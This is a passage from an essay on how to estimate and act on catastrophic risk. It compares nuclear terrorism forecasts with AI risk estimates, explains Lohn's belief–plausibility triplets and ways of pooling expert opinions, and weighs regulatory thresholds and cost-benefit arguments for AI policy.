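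The survey had other faults that surveys about AI may share. Lugar chose the experts himself and wanted to draw attention to the danger. The Wall Street Journal's Carl Bialik pointed out at the time that arms experts gain prominence and funding when people think the risk is high. Also, about 12% of all the probabilities fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each of the neighboring ranges. Booker and colleagues suspect that many respondents wrote exactly 50%, an answer people often give when they have no idea.

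A step-by-step model did not settle the matter either. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, supposed that two terrorist groups were capable of a nuclear attack and that each had a 30% chance a year of trying to get a bomb or the material for one. With his figures for theft, the black market and help from a state, an attempt had about a 20% chance of succeeding. He gave a 40% chance that the group could then make a working bomb and a 70% chance that it could deliver and detonate it. Each attempt therefore had a probability of

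0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

of ending in a nuclear explosion. At 0.6 attempts a year, this comes to about 3.4% a year and 29% over ten years, which happens to match the mean in Lugar's survey.

Mueller (2008), in *The Atomic Terrorist*, called the likelihood of atomic terrorism "vanishingly small" because a group would have to clear a series of barriers, including obtaining highly enriched uranium, recruiting specialists and keeping the plan secret for a long time. The result of such reasoning depends on the number of barriers and the chance of clearing each one. With 20 independent barriers and an even chance at each, the probability of success is about one in a million, but with ten barriers and an 80% chance at each, it is 11%.

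Nearly two decades of evidence can't reliably separate Bunn's estimate, a risk of about 3% a year, from Mueller's, which is near zero. On Bunn's figures, the 18 years from 2006 to 2024 had about a 54% chance of passing without a terrorist nuclear attack, while on Mueller's view they were almost certain to. No attack occurred, which favors Mueller by a factor of about two, too little to change the mind of anyone with firm views. The risk may also have fallen over those years, since the United States and its partners were working to secure nuclear material, as Bunn had urged. Forecasts of rare kinds of AI misuse will be hard to test for the same reasons.

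### Separating ignorance from chance

An expert who writes 50% may have good evidence that the odds are even, or may have no evidence at all. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes telling these cases apart with two measures from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

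Lohn illustrates them with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side is known to have a star, so the Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If this person has to give a single probability, they might assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones and answer 1/3.

Lohn writes such a judgment as three numbers that add up to 1:

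[certain it will happen, certain it will not, unknown]

For the die, this triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the sum of the first and the third. To get a single probability, Lohn leaves out the unknown part and divides the first number by the sum of the first two. Very different triplets can then give the same answer:

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
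|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An official who hears 25% from the first expert faces a gamble with known odds, like drawing a spade from a pack of cards, and can decide how much protection is worth buying. If the 25% comes from the second expert, who knows almost nothing about the danger, the official might do better to pay for research first or choose measures that are easy to reverse.

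The 25% in the second row is fragile, however, because it assumes that the unknown 99.6% would divide in the same way as the known 0.4%. If the unknown part were split evenly instead, the same triplet would give about 50%. If an expert had slight evidence for catastrophe and none against, as in [0.001, 0, 0.999], Lohn's formula would give 100%.

Lohn also applies the idea to the worried group and the sceptics from the 2023 project, whose initial medians were 25% and 0.1%. The triplets [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] produce those probabilities with the same Belief. Groups with these triplets would agree on the strength of the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much is unknown. Lohn thinks the two groups' Beliefs probably did differ, given their arguments, but nobody asked the participants questions that would show this.

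Combining two experts takes a few more steps. Suppose one is 15% certain of a catastrophe and the other 20%, and that both count everything else as evidence against it. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. Multiplying the numbers in pairs gives

- agreement that it will happen: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- agreement that it will not: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

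Yager's rule treats the conflict as unknown, so the combined triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives about [0.04, 0.96, 0]. But if the experts meant that everything else was unknown, their triplets would be [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.20, 0, 0.80], and the combined Belief would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. The same estimates of 15% and 20% can therefore give a combined Belief of 3% or 32%, depending on what the experts meant by the remainder.

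The choice of rule matters most when experts strongly disagree. If one expert gives [0.9, 0.1, 0] and another gives [0.1, 0.9, 0], Dempster's rule produces [0.5, 0.5, 0], which looks like the opinion of someone who knows that the odds are even. Yager's rule produces [0.09, 0.09, 0.82], which shows the disagreement as uncertainty in the third number.

Both rules assume the experts have independent evidence, but AI experts have mostly read the same research. For such cases, Lohn suggests a third method, logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average. Lohn concedes that no method suits every problem and that some can produce paradoxes. The experts must still put numbers on things they don't know, and they may do this less accurately than they estimate probabilities because they have had less practice.

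Governments also can't tell from a triplet what to do. If officials acted on Plausibility, they would have to respond to almost any disaster that nobody had studied, while acting on Belief would mean ignoring every danger without a precedent. The most useful part of the proposal, which needs no mathematics, is Lohn's recommendation that officials keep asking experts for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

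### From an estimate to a decision

Regulators in other industries set numerical limits on risk. Aviation authorities expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most an industry should impose on a member of the public, and regards 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For accidents at a single site that kill 50 or more people, it considers a frequency above 1 in 5,000 a year intolerable.

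Righetti's scenario with AI assistance would pass one of these British tests and fail another. If his results imply nearly 60,000 expected deaths a year, the average person's annual risk is about 7 in a million, far below the limit for individuals. But the scenario's yearly probability of an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths is 1%, which is 50 times the limit for an accident that kills 50. Even 0.15%, the bottom of his range, is above that limit. His central estimate without AI is also above it, so the limit can't show how much AI developers should have to do. The limit was also meant for one industrial site, not for every possible attacker in the world. Nobody can test the motives of future terrorists the way aircraft makers can test thousands of parts before anyone flies.

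AI companies mostly work with capability thresholds instead of probabilities. If tests suggest that a model can give certain kinds of dangerous help, the company adds safeguards. This is easier to check than a probability of catastrophe, but deciding which capabilities are dangerous enough still requires a judgment about risk. Righetti tries to make that judgment explicit. He argues that his scenario would reach OpenAI's level of "severe harm" because the extra deaths amount to a loss of about $100 billion a year. He also argues that it would move the threat into a more serious category in a scheme like Britain's National Risk Register. The comparison with OpenAI's level is loose, because his $100 billion is an expected loss per year, whereas OpenAI's definition describes the size of the harm if it occurs.

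Many decisions would be the same whether the risk were 1% or 25%. Suppose a catastrophe in the next ten years would cost $10 trillion, and compare two policies with invented costs and effects:

| Policy | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Benefit if the risk is 1% | Benefit if the risk is 25% | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders and repairing critical software | $2 billion | 10% | $10 billion | $250 billion | 0.2% |
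| Halting work on the most powerful AI | $1 trillion | 80% | $80 billion | $2 trillion | 12.5% |

The first policy is worthwhile at either probability, so an argument over the exact figure would only delay it. The second is worthwhile at 25% but wasteful at 1%. So the estimates matter most for the most costly policies, which are the ones Narayanan and Kapoor least want to base on them.

Bunn uses similar reasoning about nuclear terrorism. He writes that nobody can calculate the risk reliably. But he puts the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so even a 1% chance of one over ten years means an expected loss of $4 billion a year. On those figures, a program that cost $1 billion a year would break even if it removed a quarter of the risk.

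Taking a small chance into account is very different from treating it as a certainty. Henry Sokolski, in his introduction to Jenkins and Lauder's *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat* (2016), recalls Vice President Dick Cheney's argument that the United States had to treat a 1% chance of a terrorist developing a nuclear weapon as a certainty. Taken literally, this rule would justify spending up to 100 times what the risk warrants. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar danger in calculations that count everyone who might ever live. If extinction is bad enough, any probability above zero outweighs every other concern, and it no longer matters whether the estimate is 25% or one in a billion.

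Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One reader raised a strong objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and a good policy should also work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly ask those who want to restrict people's freedom to justify it, but rejecting a halt to AI development also depends on a view of how likely catastrophe is.

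Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which p(doom) doesn't measure. In the table, this change is the share of the risk removed, and it may be as uncertain as the probability itself. Researchers can partly measure it for misuse, for example by testing how often criminals get past a safeguard. For loss of control, Christiano noted that it is hard even to define what the risk would be without safety work.

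The Cosmos Institute essay argues that institutions can act without a probability of catastrophe, as governments do when they prepare for pandemics. They can fund several approaches at once, start with cheap, reversible measures, and commit more money as they reach observable milestones or when harm passes a set level. This suits most kinds of misuse, because small attacks are likely to give some warning of larger ones. It is riskier for loss of control. If the first serious failure were irreversible, a government that waited for observable harm would act too late. To decide how much to spend beforehand, it would need some idea of how likely such a failure is.
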